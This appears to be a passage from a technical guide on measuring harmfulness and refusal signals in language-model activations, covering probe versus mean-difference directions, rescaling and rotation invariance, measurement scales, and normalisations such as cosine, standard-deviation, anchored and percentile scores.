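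The conversion matters most when a few coordinates are very large. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another has a standard deviation of 141, like the largest one in Llama 2 7B. If the probe learns equal standardised weights, β = (1, 1), the raw weights are (2, 0.007), and the raw direction lies almost entirely along the first coordinate. Applying (1, 1) to raw activations would instead give a score that depends almost entirely on the second. The directions (1, 1) and (2, 0.007) are about 45° apart.

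Standardising also changes what the probe learns, because the penalty applies to β instead of w. Two probes trained with the same C, one on raw and one on standardised activations, can therefore point in different directions even after the conversion.

### Why the probe and the mean difference point in different directions

A mean-difference direction depends only on the two class averages. A probe also takes into account how much activations vary within each class, since a coordinate with a large average difference is of little use for classification if it varies even more among prompts of the same class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older classifier, expresses this in a formula:

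w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ(harmful) − μ(harmless))

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. If the classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, logistic regression finds the same direction, given enough data. If activations varied equally in all directions within each class, Σ⁻¹ would only rescale the mean difference, so LDA would give the mean-difference direction.

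Suppose harmful prompts average 12 higher than harmless ones in one coordinate and 4 higher in another, with within-class standard deviations of 12 and 2. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, LDA divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (12/144, 4/4), or about (0.08, 1). The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, while the mean difference, (12, 4), points mostly along the first. The cosine between the two directions is 0.39. If both classes are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.94 for LDA and 0.78 for the mean difference.

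When coordinates vary together, a probe can give weight to a coordinate in which the classes do not differ. For example, if one coordinate contains the signal plus noise and another contains only that same noise, the best score subtracts the second from the first. A large weight is therefore not evidence that the classes differ in that coordinate.

There are usually fewer prompts than coordinates, so Σ has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a constant λ to each coordinate's variance. When λ is very large, the formula returns the mean difference, and as λ falls, it accounts more for the within-class spread. Sadeghi and Becker measured directions across this range for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The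 cosine between these best-detecting directions and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46.

The direction that detected best did not have the largest effect on the models' behaviour. For truthfulness, when both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, adding the direction at λ equal to the average variance shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding the mean difference did. A better detector therefore isn't necessarily a better measure of a signal that influences the model.

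The two methods differ less on ordinary sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer started from the mean difference and optimised the direction for AUC, which raised the AUC from 0.975 to 0.982. The direction turned by only 9° on average, probably because of where it started. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the optimised direction detected 80% of harmful prompts, up from 71%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* computes an LDA direction for each layer and reports a gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points in F1, which combines missed and false detections.

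Logistic and mean-difference directions agree more closely when the classes separate more cleanly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two and found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in a Qwen and a Llama model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the average was 0.80.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, published in November 2026, reports a much lower cosine between a probe's direction and the mean difference: 0.46, an angle of 63°. Of 784 factual questions given to Qwen3 1.7B, the paper compares the 147 that the model refused with the 402 that it answered wrongly. It uses activations from the last prompt token at layer 28, after the final normalisation. The probe was a logistic regression with C = 1, fitted after the activations were standardised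 and reduced to their 16 main axes of variation. Its direction was converted to raw coordinates before the cosine was calculated. For questions about events after the model's training data ends, which included all the refusals, the cosine was 0.36.

The within-class spread explains much of this. The mean difference lay almost entirely in the plane of the two largest axes of variation, where the wrong answers were most spread out, while the probe direction had only 47% of its length there. The vocabulary items that best matched the probe direction were mostly forms of "as", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Those that best matched the mean difference also included words such as "current" and "present", so the mean difference evidently reflected the topic of the refused questions as well as the refusal. These were refusals for lack of knowledge, and the study did not test whether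 the model represents refusals of harmful requests along the same direction.

The probe's logit in this study seems to track the reply's opening word more than a decision to refuse. Adding the probe direction at 0.9 times the activation's usual length made 97% of wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. Just forcing the reply to begin with "As" produced refusals in 37% of cases.

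Two directions with a low cosine can still give similar scores. The same study took a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many reusable components. This direction was 81° from the probe's, yet it separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe. The ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, including those in which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by the covariance of the data, which makes the cosine equal to the correlation between the two sets of scores. Across 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, this version predicted how well a probe would work on another dataset (R² of at least 0.93), while the ordinary cosine sometimes predicted almost nothing (R² as low as 0.06). Anyone choosing between a probe and a mean difference can compute this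 correlation directly by scoring the same prompts with both.

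## Why the raw size of a score is not fixed by what the model does

A model's behaviour does not determine the raw size of its projections. Changing a model's weights can produce a second model that assigns the same probability to every next token, whatever the prompt, but whose projections are all ten times as large. Rotating the residual stream also changes the direction used for the projection without changing the model's replies.

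### Rescaling the residual stream

Take a model whose blocks receive the residual stream through RMSNorm, such as Llama, and choose a positive number c. Multiply every token's starting vector (its embedding) by c. Then multiply the last matrix of every attention block and MLP by c, along with any constant added after it, so that everything the blocks add to the stream becomes c times as large. Leave all other weights alone. The computation now runs as follows:

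1. The first block starts from cx instead of x. As Zhang and Sennrich point out, RMS(cx) = c·RMS(x), so c cancels and RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x).
2. The block therefore receives the same input as before and does the same computation up to its last matrix, which makes its output c times as large.
3. The new activation is cx + c·output = c(x + output), which is c times the old one.
4. The same happens at every later block. The final normalisation removes c before the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

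The rescaled copy gives exactly the same replies, but its activations are c times as long. The mean difference r is also c times as long, so dividing it by its length gives the same r̂ as before, and every projection grows by the factor c:

r̂·(cx) = c(r̂·x)

With c = 10, the average harmless prompt in the running example has a projection of 40 instead of 4, and the average harmful prompt 160 instead of 16. The class gap grows from 12 to 120 and the spread within each class from 4 to 40, so the separation d′ stays at 3. Cosine scores do not change.

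Real models need a few adjustments. The code for RMSNorm adds a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant does not grow with c. It rarely matters, since it is 0.00001 in Llama 3, while a typical coordinate at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B has a within-class variance of about 0.01. Some models reuse the embedding matrix to score the possible next tokens, so multiplying it by c would multiply those scores too. Dividing the gains of the final normalisation by c cancels this. Gemma 3 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so there one multiplies the gains of that normalisation by c instead.

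The factor c is the same at every layer, so it does not change the ratio between projections at two layers. Activations also grow with depth, which is a separate problem.

A difference in scale between two models is not evidence that one represents anything more strongly than the other. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B imply that a typical coordinate varies more than 600 times as widely in Gemma. Gemma could therefore easily show a far larger gap between harmful and harmless prompts even if both models separated them equally well.

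In practice, the scale seems to depend heavily on the training settings. According to *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026), noise in the training updates makes the weight matrices grow, while weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. These effects balance when the matrices reach a size proportional to √(learning rate / weight decay), so quadrupling the learning rate would double the typical weight. When the researchers added trainable multipliers without weight decay to a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the blocks' outputs kept growing during training. They attribute this growth to the same freedom to rescale the stream.

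Raw units have already misled researchers who steer models by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the replies. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) re-examined an apparent finding that concepts become easier to steer as models get larger, and concluded that it was an artefact of measurement. Across the sizes of Qwen3, adding the raw direction once moved an activation by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size.

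### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation turns every activation in the same way without changing its length. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing the model's output. The paper used this to make models smaller, by rotating the stream so that some coordinates carried little information and then deleting those coordinates.

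The gains of RMSNorm stand in the way at first, because each gain belongs to one coordinate. With gains of 1 and 0.5, the activation (3, 4) has its 4 halved. A quarter turn changes it to (−4, 3), and now the 3 is halved instead. But a block multiplies the normalised activation by the gains and then by its first matrix, so one can multiply the gains into that matrix beforehand and set them all to 1. What remains of RMSNorm only divides by the activation's size, which a rotation does not affect. Writing Q for the rotation matrix,

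RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x)

Next, rotate the embeddings and everything the blocks add to the stream by Q, and build the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, into the first matrix of every block and into the final matrix that scores the next tokens. Each block then undoes the rotation on its way in and applies it again on its way out:

(W Qᵀ)(Q·RMSNorm(x)) = W·RMSNorm(x)

All the layers have to share one Q, because the stream adds their outputs. A model that uses the same embedding matrix at the first and final steps also needs a separate copy for the final step. For models with LayerNorm, Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the mean subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the method to matrices with more rows than columns. These matrices give the activations more entries without changing the output,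 so the model's behaviour does not determine even how many entries its activations have.

If we rotate the stream, we have to rotate the direction with it to get the same projection. In the earlier example, the activation (5, 0) had a projection of 3 onto r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). After a quarter turn, the activation is (0, 5) and the direction is (−0.8, 0.6), so the projection is still 3. The old direction would give 4. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random rotation leaves the old and new directions with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Using the old direction would then give a class gap of around 0.15 instead of 12.

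Nothing in training aligns the coordinates of separately trained models, and the models are not exact rotated copies of each other. So a frozen direction from one model has no meaning in another until someone estimates a map between their activations and applies it to the direction. Checkpoints of one model at least start from the same coordinates.

*QuaRot* (2024) rotates real language models before rounding their weights and activations to fewer bits. A refusal direction taken from the original model would not work on the rotated version, although the two versions compute the same function before the rounding.

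*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested how such changes affect a measurement. The study applied five rotations to each of five small models and checked that the models still chose the same output tokens. It then used a published method to decide from the activations whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. This method chooses how many dimensions to keep by comparing the activations with copies whose values have been shuffled within each coordinate. In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of dimensions for 79% of passages and the final decision for 26%. Changing only the random seed, without a rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions.

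Two alternative scores in the same study, both built from dot products between activations, changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the passages about as well. A score can change under a rotation when its calculation treats the coordinate axes as special. Standardising each coordinate before training a penalised probe does this too.

### Which quantities survive which changes

Rescaling and rotation are special cases of a more general problem. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a model's internal representations should specify which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description. If a quantity varies between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of that function. They distinguish three families of change, each contained in the one before:

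- An affine transformation, x → Ax + t, can stretch the activations by different amounts in different directions, as well as rotate and shift them. A can be any matrix that has an inverse.
- A similarity transformation, x → sQx + t, rotates them, multiplies them all by one positive number s, and shifts them.
- An isometry, x → Qx + t, only rotates and shifts them.

The table shows how each of these families affects the quantities used in this literature, assuming the researcher recomputes every direction and probe after the change. The row on AUC and d′ follows from the same algebra, and the other rows summarise results from Yao and colleagues.

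| Quantity | Affine | Similarity | Isometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (number of independent dimensions) of centred activations | Same | Same | Same |
| Output of a probe refitted without a penalty | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two mean-difference directions | Changes | Same | Same |
| AUC and d′ of projections onto a mean difference | Changes | Same | Same |
| Length of a mean difference (the class gap) | Changes | Changes | Same |
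| Output of a probe refitted with an L2 penalty | Changes | Changes | Same |

The shift t cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. It does not cancel in a single activation's length, projection or cosine score, so a rotation leaves these unchanged only if t is zero. RMSNorm guarantees that t is zero for the residual stream, because adding a constant vector to the stream changes what the next block receives. The model's computation therefore fixes the position of the zero vector, but the zero vector still does not represent an absence of refusal.

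The two probe rows differ because the same L2 penalty constrains a probe less when activations are larger. Training with the same penalty on a copy of the model with c = 10 will therefore usually produce larger logits, so the probe will look more confident even though the copy behaves identically to the original. Most published probes belong in the last row because they use a penalty, without which the length of w usually does not converge.

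In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the changes that can leave the model's behaviour the same are rotations and rescalings, which don't affect cosines. A general stretch would lengthen some activations more than others, and RMSNorm would not cancel it. Cosines are less reliable elsewhere in the model. An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products between query and key vectors. Doubling one coordinate in every query and halving it in every key preserves these dot products but changes the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues show that the rotary position encoding used in most current models restricts such changes but still allows some of them. Cosines measured after normalisation have a similar problem, because doubling a gain and halving the weights that multiply the same coordinate in the next matrix changes the cosines without changing the model's output.

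Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much cosines can change in small image classifiers, which allow a general stretch of the activations. Cain multiplied the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and the final layer by that matrix's inverse. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine between two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a network that recognises digits and 0.05 in one that classifies photographs.

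Separately trained language models may also differ by more than a rotation and a rescaling. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, two models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine transformation. Such a transformation can change angles (see the table), so even the cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction could differ between the two models.

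### Why a probe's weights are not a mean difference

Software stores both a probe's weights and a mean difference as a list with one number per coordinate, but Yao and colleagues argue that they are different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while a probe's weight vector is a rule for turning an activation into a number. They differ in the way that a distance differs from a price per unit of distance. Changing from kilometres to metres multiplies the distance by 1,000 and divides the price per unit by 1,000, so the total price stays the same.

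In symbols, when activations change from x to Ax, a mean difference v and a probe's weights w change as follows:

v → Av

w → (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The two changes cancel in the product w·v, the gap between the classes in the probe's logit. In an earlier example, the mean difference v was (12, 4) and an LDA probe had weights w of about (0.08, 1). Doubling the first coordinate changes v to (24, 4) and w to about (0.04, 1). The product w·v is 5 in both cases, but the cosine between the two vectors falls from 0.39 to 0.21. Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can convert one kind of object into the other without assuming something about lengths and angles.

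Rotating the residual stream turns both vectors in the same way, and rescaling it changes only their lengths, so comparing their directions by cosine is valid in a residual stream with RMSNorm. Adding a probe's raw weights to an activation is harder to justify. In the copy with c = 10, activations are ten times as long and the probe weights that give the same logits are a tenth as long, so adding the weights changes an activation by only a hundredth as much relative to its length.

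A single mean difference can be used in two ways. Arditi and colleagues added it to activations at full length, but used only its direction to suppress refusal. Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid but object to treating them as evidence for the same "refusal direction", because the vector's length affects only the first.

### "More than" and "twice as much"

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) review his system in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. On an ordinal scale, such as a ranking, only the order matters. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the unit and the zero are arbitrary, so one can compare differences but not say that 20° is twice as hot as 10°. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is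 arbitrary, so "twice as long" makes sense.

For a given model, reading point and direction, a raw projection is like a temperature in Celsius, in that differences can be compared but zero does not mean that the quantity is absent. If harmless prompts average 4, and prompts A and B have projections of 10 and 15, then A is 6 units above that average and B is 11, so B is about 1.8 times as far from it. This ratio stays the same if the unit or the zero point changes. Saying that B has "1.5 times the refusal" of A would be justified only if a projection of zero meant no refusal.

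Percentage changes have the same problem, because they depend on where zero is. If training lowers the average projection of harmful prompts from 16 to 10, the average falls by 38%. Measured from the harmless average of 4, it falls by 50%. If the harmful average had instead gone from −18 to −24, the same drop of 6 would have increased the size of the number by a third.

| Score | "More than" | "Twice as much" |
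|---|---|---|
| Projection or uncalibrated logit, one model and one direction or probe | Yes | Only for distances from a stated baseline |
| Projection, separately trained models | No | No |
| Cosine score, one model and direction | Yes | No |
| Calibrated logit | Yes | Yes, for the odds that the label applies |
| Separation d′ | Yes | Yes, for the gap relative to the spread |

The cosine has a fixed unit and a fixed zero, but doubling the component along the direction does not double the cosine. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed for any score that ranks examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that thresholds do not carry over from one kind of estimator to another, because a logistic probe has its boundary at zero and a raw projection onto a mean difference does not.

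These readings concern the position of an activation along a direction. Treating equal steps along that direction as equal steps in the strength of refusal is a further assumption. Narens (1981) observes that assigning a variable to a type of scale implicitly makes empirical assumptions about it. A projection can show at most that refusal is stronger in one case than in another, and only if tests show that higher scores go with stronger refusal.

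Velleman and Wilkinson reject Stevens's further rule that the type of scale determines which statistics a researcher may compute. They recount a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling first-year students unusually low football jersey numbers. The numbers are only labels, but averaging them was a sensible way to test the accusation. Likewise, a t-test comparing the projections of two groups of prompts gives the same result for any unit and any zero, so an arbitrary unit or zero is no reason to avoid the test.

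### The objection that a trained model has only one geometry

Training produces one particular set of weights, and its lengths and angles are facts about that set, even if it could be rotated or rescaled. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that any property a rotation or rescaling would change belongs to the weights and the training that produced them, not to the function the model computes. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the property is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

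The objection justifies comparing two prompts within one model, where both activations come from the same weights. It also gives some support for comparing models trained with the same settings, since the balance that Velikanov and colleagues describe would tend to give them similar scales. It does not justify a table that compares raw projections from a Llama model with those from a Gemma model. It also does not justify reusing a frozen direction from one training run in another, because two runs with identical settings but different random starting weights end up with different coordinates.

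## Putting scores on a common scale

The rescaled copy described above gives the same replies as the original model, but its projections are ten times as large. Researchers remove such arbitrary factors by normalising, usually by dividing the projection by a quantity that grows by the same factor. Any of the five normalisations below would give both models the same scores, but how much higher one prompt scores than another depends on which normalisation is used, and in one case so does which prompt scores higher.

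Prompt A still has a projection of 10 and an activation length of 50, prompt B has a projection of 15 and an activation length of 100, and the class averages are 4 and 16. Suppose the projections in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 (not 4, as in the probe example), and activations at this reading point have an average length of 75.

| Normalisation | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B |
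|---|---|---|---|
| Own length | projection / ‖x‖ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average length | projection / average ‖x‖ | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | (projection − m₀) / σ | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Anchors | (projection − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Percentile rank | share of harmless prompts with a lower projection | 97.7% | 99.99% |

Here m₀ and m₁ are the average projections of harmless and harmful prompts, and σ is the standard deviation within a class. B's score is 0.75 times A's in the first row, 1.5 times in the second, and 1.8 times in the third and fourth.

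### Dividing by the prompt's own activation length

The first normalisation is the cosine score. It removes differences in the length of activation vectors between prompts, layers and models, but the mean that all activations share still shifts every score.

Dividing activations by their length seems to discard little information that distinguishes classes. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained three kinds of probe on seven models, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes on activations scaled to length one did about as well as probes on the raw activations, while probes given only the length performed near chance. They did not test harmful requests or refusal.

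The division changes the ranking of prompts more often when the lengths of their activations vary more. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths at the last prompt token were fairly uniform in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more in most layers of Gemma. Reversals like the one between A and B are therefore probably more common in Gemma.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tested what normalisation does for detection. Its detector computes an LDA direction for each layer, takes the cosine between that direction and the last token's activation, and passes seven features of the resulting curve to a small classifier. The features include the curve's final value and the layer at which it first crosses a threshold. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports the following average F1 scores:

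| Scaled to length one | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Direction only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Direction and activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Full normalisation raised F1 by 1.8 to 2.3 points, and most of the gain came from scaling the activation. The paper calls this step critical for comparing layers. But better detection does not prove that the strengths are comparable, because F1 depends only on which prompts fall on the correct side of a threshold. Replacing every final score with 1 or 0 according to its side would leave F1 unchanged but remove all information about strength.

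Angles can also appear to work better than projections because the two scores use different directions. In layers 2 to 20 of small Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer found that projections onto a mean difference separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC below 0.80, while an angle-based score stayed above 0.95. But the angle-based score used its own optimised direction, which across all 12 models in the study was about 73° from the mean difference at the layer chosen for detection. At that layer, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the angle-based score detected 61% of harmful ones, compared with 71% for the mean difference.

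### Dividing by the average activation length

A researcher can instead divide every projection at a reading point by the average length of all activations there. This removes the effects of the model's overall scale and of activations growing through the layers. It preserves the ranking of prompts but leaves the zero point arbitrary.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) uses this unit to compare layers, averaging the length of the final prompt token's activation over twenty prompts. Other researchers use it to set the length of a vector they add to activations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* expresses the added vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length, because activations tend to be longer in larger models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the median activation length across the tokens of nine sentences, so a strength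 of 1 adds a vector of that length.

The median is safer than the mean for summarizing activation lengths across many token positions, because a few tokens can have enormous activations. If 99 tokens have activations of length 50 and one has an activation of length 2,600, the median is 50 but the mean is 75.5. Dividing by the mean instead of the median would make every score about a third lower. Averaging only at the token position where the score is taken also avoids most of this problem.

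Both kinds of length include parts of the activation unrelated to harmfulness. Suppose that fine-tuning added such a component and doubled the average length from 75 to 150. The class gap of 12 would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 of the average length, although harmful and harmless prompts would be as far apart as before and just as easy to distinguish. The fall would still reflect a real change in the next block's input, because layer normalisation would roughly halve the harmfulness component. Dividing the gap by a length is therefore suitable for measuring how large the signal is in a block's input, but not how clearly the model distinguishes the classes.

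### Dividing by a standard deviation

The standard deviation measures only how much the projections vary, so an unrelated component does not affect it. Subtracting the harmless average first makes zero the score of an average harmless prompt. A then lies 2.0 standard deviations above zero, and B lies 3.7 above it.

These values depend on which prompts supply the standard deviation. Some researchers use only harmless prompts, and others use the spread within each class or the spread of both classes pooled together. Pooling brings the class gap into the unit. In an equal mixture, each class average lies half the gap, or 6 units, from the overall average, so the variance is

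σ² + (gap/2)² = 9 + 36 = 45

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 45, or about 6.7, so the gap of 12 is 4 within-class deviations but only about 1.8 pooled ones. A would lie 0.9 pooled deviations above the harmless average, and B 1.6. The pooled deviation also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. If only a tenth were harmful, it would be 4.7, and the gap would be about 2.6 pooled deviations.

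With equally sized classes, the gap can never exceed 2 pooled deviations, however well the classes separate. Writing d′ for the gap in within-class deviations,

gap in pooled deviations = d′ / √(1 + d′²/4)

If fine-tuning halved d′ from 8 to 4, the pooled figure would fall only from 1.94 to 1.79, so a researcher using it could easily miss the weakened signal.

The refusal coordinate in EmoRSS, the method for reducing unnecessary refusals of emotional requests, uses a pooled deviation. Miao and colleagues define it as

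q(h) = w·h / σ_q

where h is the activation at the last token before the reply, w is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and σ_q is the standard deviation of w·h over requests with a calm opening sentence. Those requests came from one half of a set of 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, so σ_q includes the gap between the classes. The formula does not subtract an average, so its zero is arbitrary. This does not affect the coordinate's main use, which is to measure how far q moves when an emotional sentence replaces the calm one, because the missing constant cancels.

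A one-unit step along the refusal direction changed the refusal rate by different amounts in Miao and colleagues' two models, although they describe the coordinate as a common scale for changes along that direction. Adding one σ_q raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.2% to 24.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.3% to 8.9% in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3, a random control direction had exactly the same effect.

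Even when scores are measured in standard deviations of harmless prompts, the same score can be rarer for one direction than for another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured harmfulness and refusal in Gemma 4 31B this way, using 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Only 0.1% of these prompts scored above 3.44 deviations for harmfulness, compared with 1% for refusal, because the two distributions had different shapes. Karne also warns against directly comparing scores between models when each uses its own harmless deviation.

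A narrow reference set of harmless prompts inflates the scores. If the set contained only cooking questions, with the same average projection but half the spread, A would score 4.0 instead of 2.0.

### Separation and AUC

Reblitz-Richardson reports a separation d′ of 5.01 for the harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS-20B, somewhat more than the 4 in the example. If both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, the AUC follows from d′ in four steps:

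1. Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The AUC is the probability that the harmful prompt's score minus the harmless prompt's score is positive.
2. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the class gap.
3. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ.
4. Zero therefore lies gap/(√2·σ) standard deviations below the mean of the difference.

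Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

AUC = Φ(gap / (√2·σ)) = Φ(d′/√2)

For the example, this gives an AUC of Φ(2.83), or 0.998. If the classes have different spreads, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ². Raising the harmful prompts' standard deviation to 5 would lower the AUC to 0.980, but the gap would still be 4 standard deviations of the harmless prompts, because that measure doesn't depend on how widely the harmful prompts vary.

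The next table gives the AUC for several separations, along with the share of harmful prompts detected at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones:

| d′ | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% |

Raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 0.161 to the AUC, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.002. Once almost every harmful prompt scores higher than almost every harmless one, moving the classes further apart barely changes their order. With 128 prompts in each class, there are 16,384 pairs to compare. At a d′ of 6, only about 0.2 of those pairs would be in the wrong order on average, so the measured AUC would usually be exactly 1, and it would also be 1 at a d′ of 60. Two models that both have an AUC of 1 may therefore differ greatly in separation.

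A small difference between high AUCs can also reflect a substantial difference in d′. The refusal probes of Miao and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.998 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.990 for Qwen3 8B. If the scores for refused and non-refused requests followed bell curves of equal width, d′ would be about 4.1 for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. But if about half the requests were refused, dividing the gap between the mean scores by the standard deviation of all the scores together would give about 1.8 and 1.7, which would hide most of the difference between the models.

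In Llorente-Saguer's 12 small models, mean-difference directions with AUCs of 0.961 and 0.989 detected 53% and 87% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The bell-curve formula is fairly close, predicting 57% and 82%. It is less accurate for ShieldGemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, whose AUC of 0.939 implies a detection rate of about 44%, while the measured rate was 30%. The detection rate at a strict threshold depends heavily on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and real scores need not follow a bell curve in that range. It is therefore better to compute d′ from the scores themselves and plot them than to convert a published AUC.

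Some papers report a measure of spread alongside the AUC. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones of the kind that models wrongly refuse. At the layer where the two groups differed most, a probe had an AUC of 0.858, and the ratio of between-class to within-class separation was 0.357. The ratio describes the original activation space, while the AUC describes the probe's output, so the formula above can't convert one into the other.

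Both d′ and AUC depend on the prompts used to build the direction as well as on the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction contrasted prompts framed as a test with prompts framed as ordinary use, and Noël combined six wordings of each frame while keeping the tasks identical. The average cosine was 0.37 between directions built from different wordings and 0.9995 between directions built from the same wording but different tasks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in an AUC-based score. Averaging over many wordings would have made the comparison more reliable, while adding more test items would hardly have helped.

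### Anchoring at the two class averages

Anchoring puts the average harmless prompt at 0 and the average harmful prompt at 1, which gives the score α that Marshall and colleagues use. A prompt can score below 0 or above 1.

The anchored score equals the score in within-class deviations divided by d′, so A's 2.0 deviations become 2.0/4 = 0.50. Anchoring removes the unit, the zero point and the size of the class gap. If fine-tuning halved the gap from 12 to 6 and a researcher recalculated both anchors, the average harmful prompt would still score 1. Recalculated anchors can show where a prompt lies between the two classes, but not whether the classes have moved closer together. To detect that, the researcher has to keep the original model's anchors, which is valid only if the direction and the model's overall scale still match.

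You also can't tell from an anchored score how much the classes overlap. With a gap of 12 and a within-class deviation of 3, harmless prompts typically vary by 0.25 around 0. If the gap were only 1, they would vary by 3, and many would score above the harmful average. The anchors would also be unreliable, because a small error in either average would greatly change the gap. An anchored score is therefore hard to interpret without d′.

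The choice of harmful prompts determines what a score of 1 means. In Karne's data, refused requests had an average harmfulness reading of 3.06 harmless deviations when worded indirectly and 4.90 when worded bluntly. If the harmless average is 0, a prompt with a reading of 2.45 would score 0.80 when the indirect requests define a score of 1, and 0.50 when the blunt ones do.

### Percentile rank

A percentile rank is the share of prompts in a reference set that score lower. If harmless prompts follow the bell curve in the example, A scores higher than 97.7% of them and B scores higher than 99.99%. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranks unchanged, even if it changes the unit, the zero point or the shape of the distribution. Percentile ranks are therefore useful when a few extreme values would distort a standard deviation.

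However, ranks discard the distances between scores. Moving from a projection of 4 to 7 raises a prompt from the 50th to the 84th percentile, a gain of 34 points. Moving from A's 10 to B's 15 is a larger step but adds only about 2 points. Ranks also need a large reference set to distinguish high scores. Only about 1 harmless prompt in 8,000 would score above B, so B would almost certainly outrank all the prompts in a reference set of 128. It would then get the same rank, 100%, as a prompt with a projection of 50.

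Changing the reference set can shift even moderately high ranks. Karne set thresholds for seven safety monitors, including two activation probes and a version of Zhao's cluster score, so that each flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Both sets had gone through the same filters, but 79% of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts. Depending on the monitor, a score at the 99th percentile of WildChat fell between about the 96th and 98th percentiles of LMSYS.

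## Checking that a higher score means more

Normalising a score gives it a usable unit, but the score may still be mostly sampling noise, or depend on the wording of the prompts instead of harmfulness or refusal. A researcher can test for both problems within one model before comparing scores from different layers, checkpoints or models.

### Stability under a new sample of prompts

A different sample of prompts would give a somewhat different direction. To see how much the direction varies, one can randomly split both the harmful and the harmless prompts in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. If the classes did not differ at all, this cosine would be close to 0.

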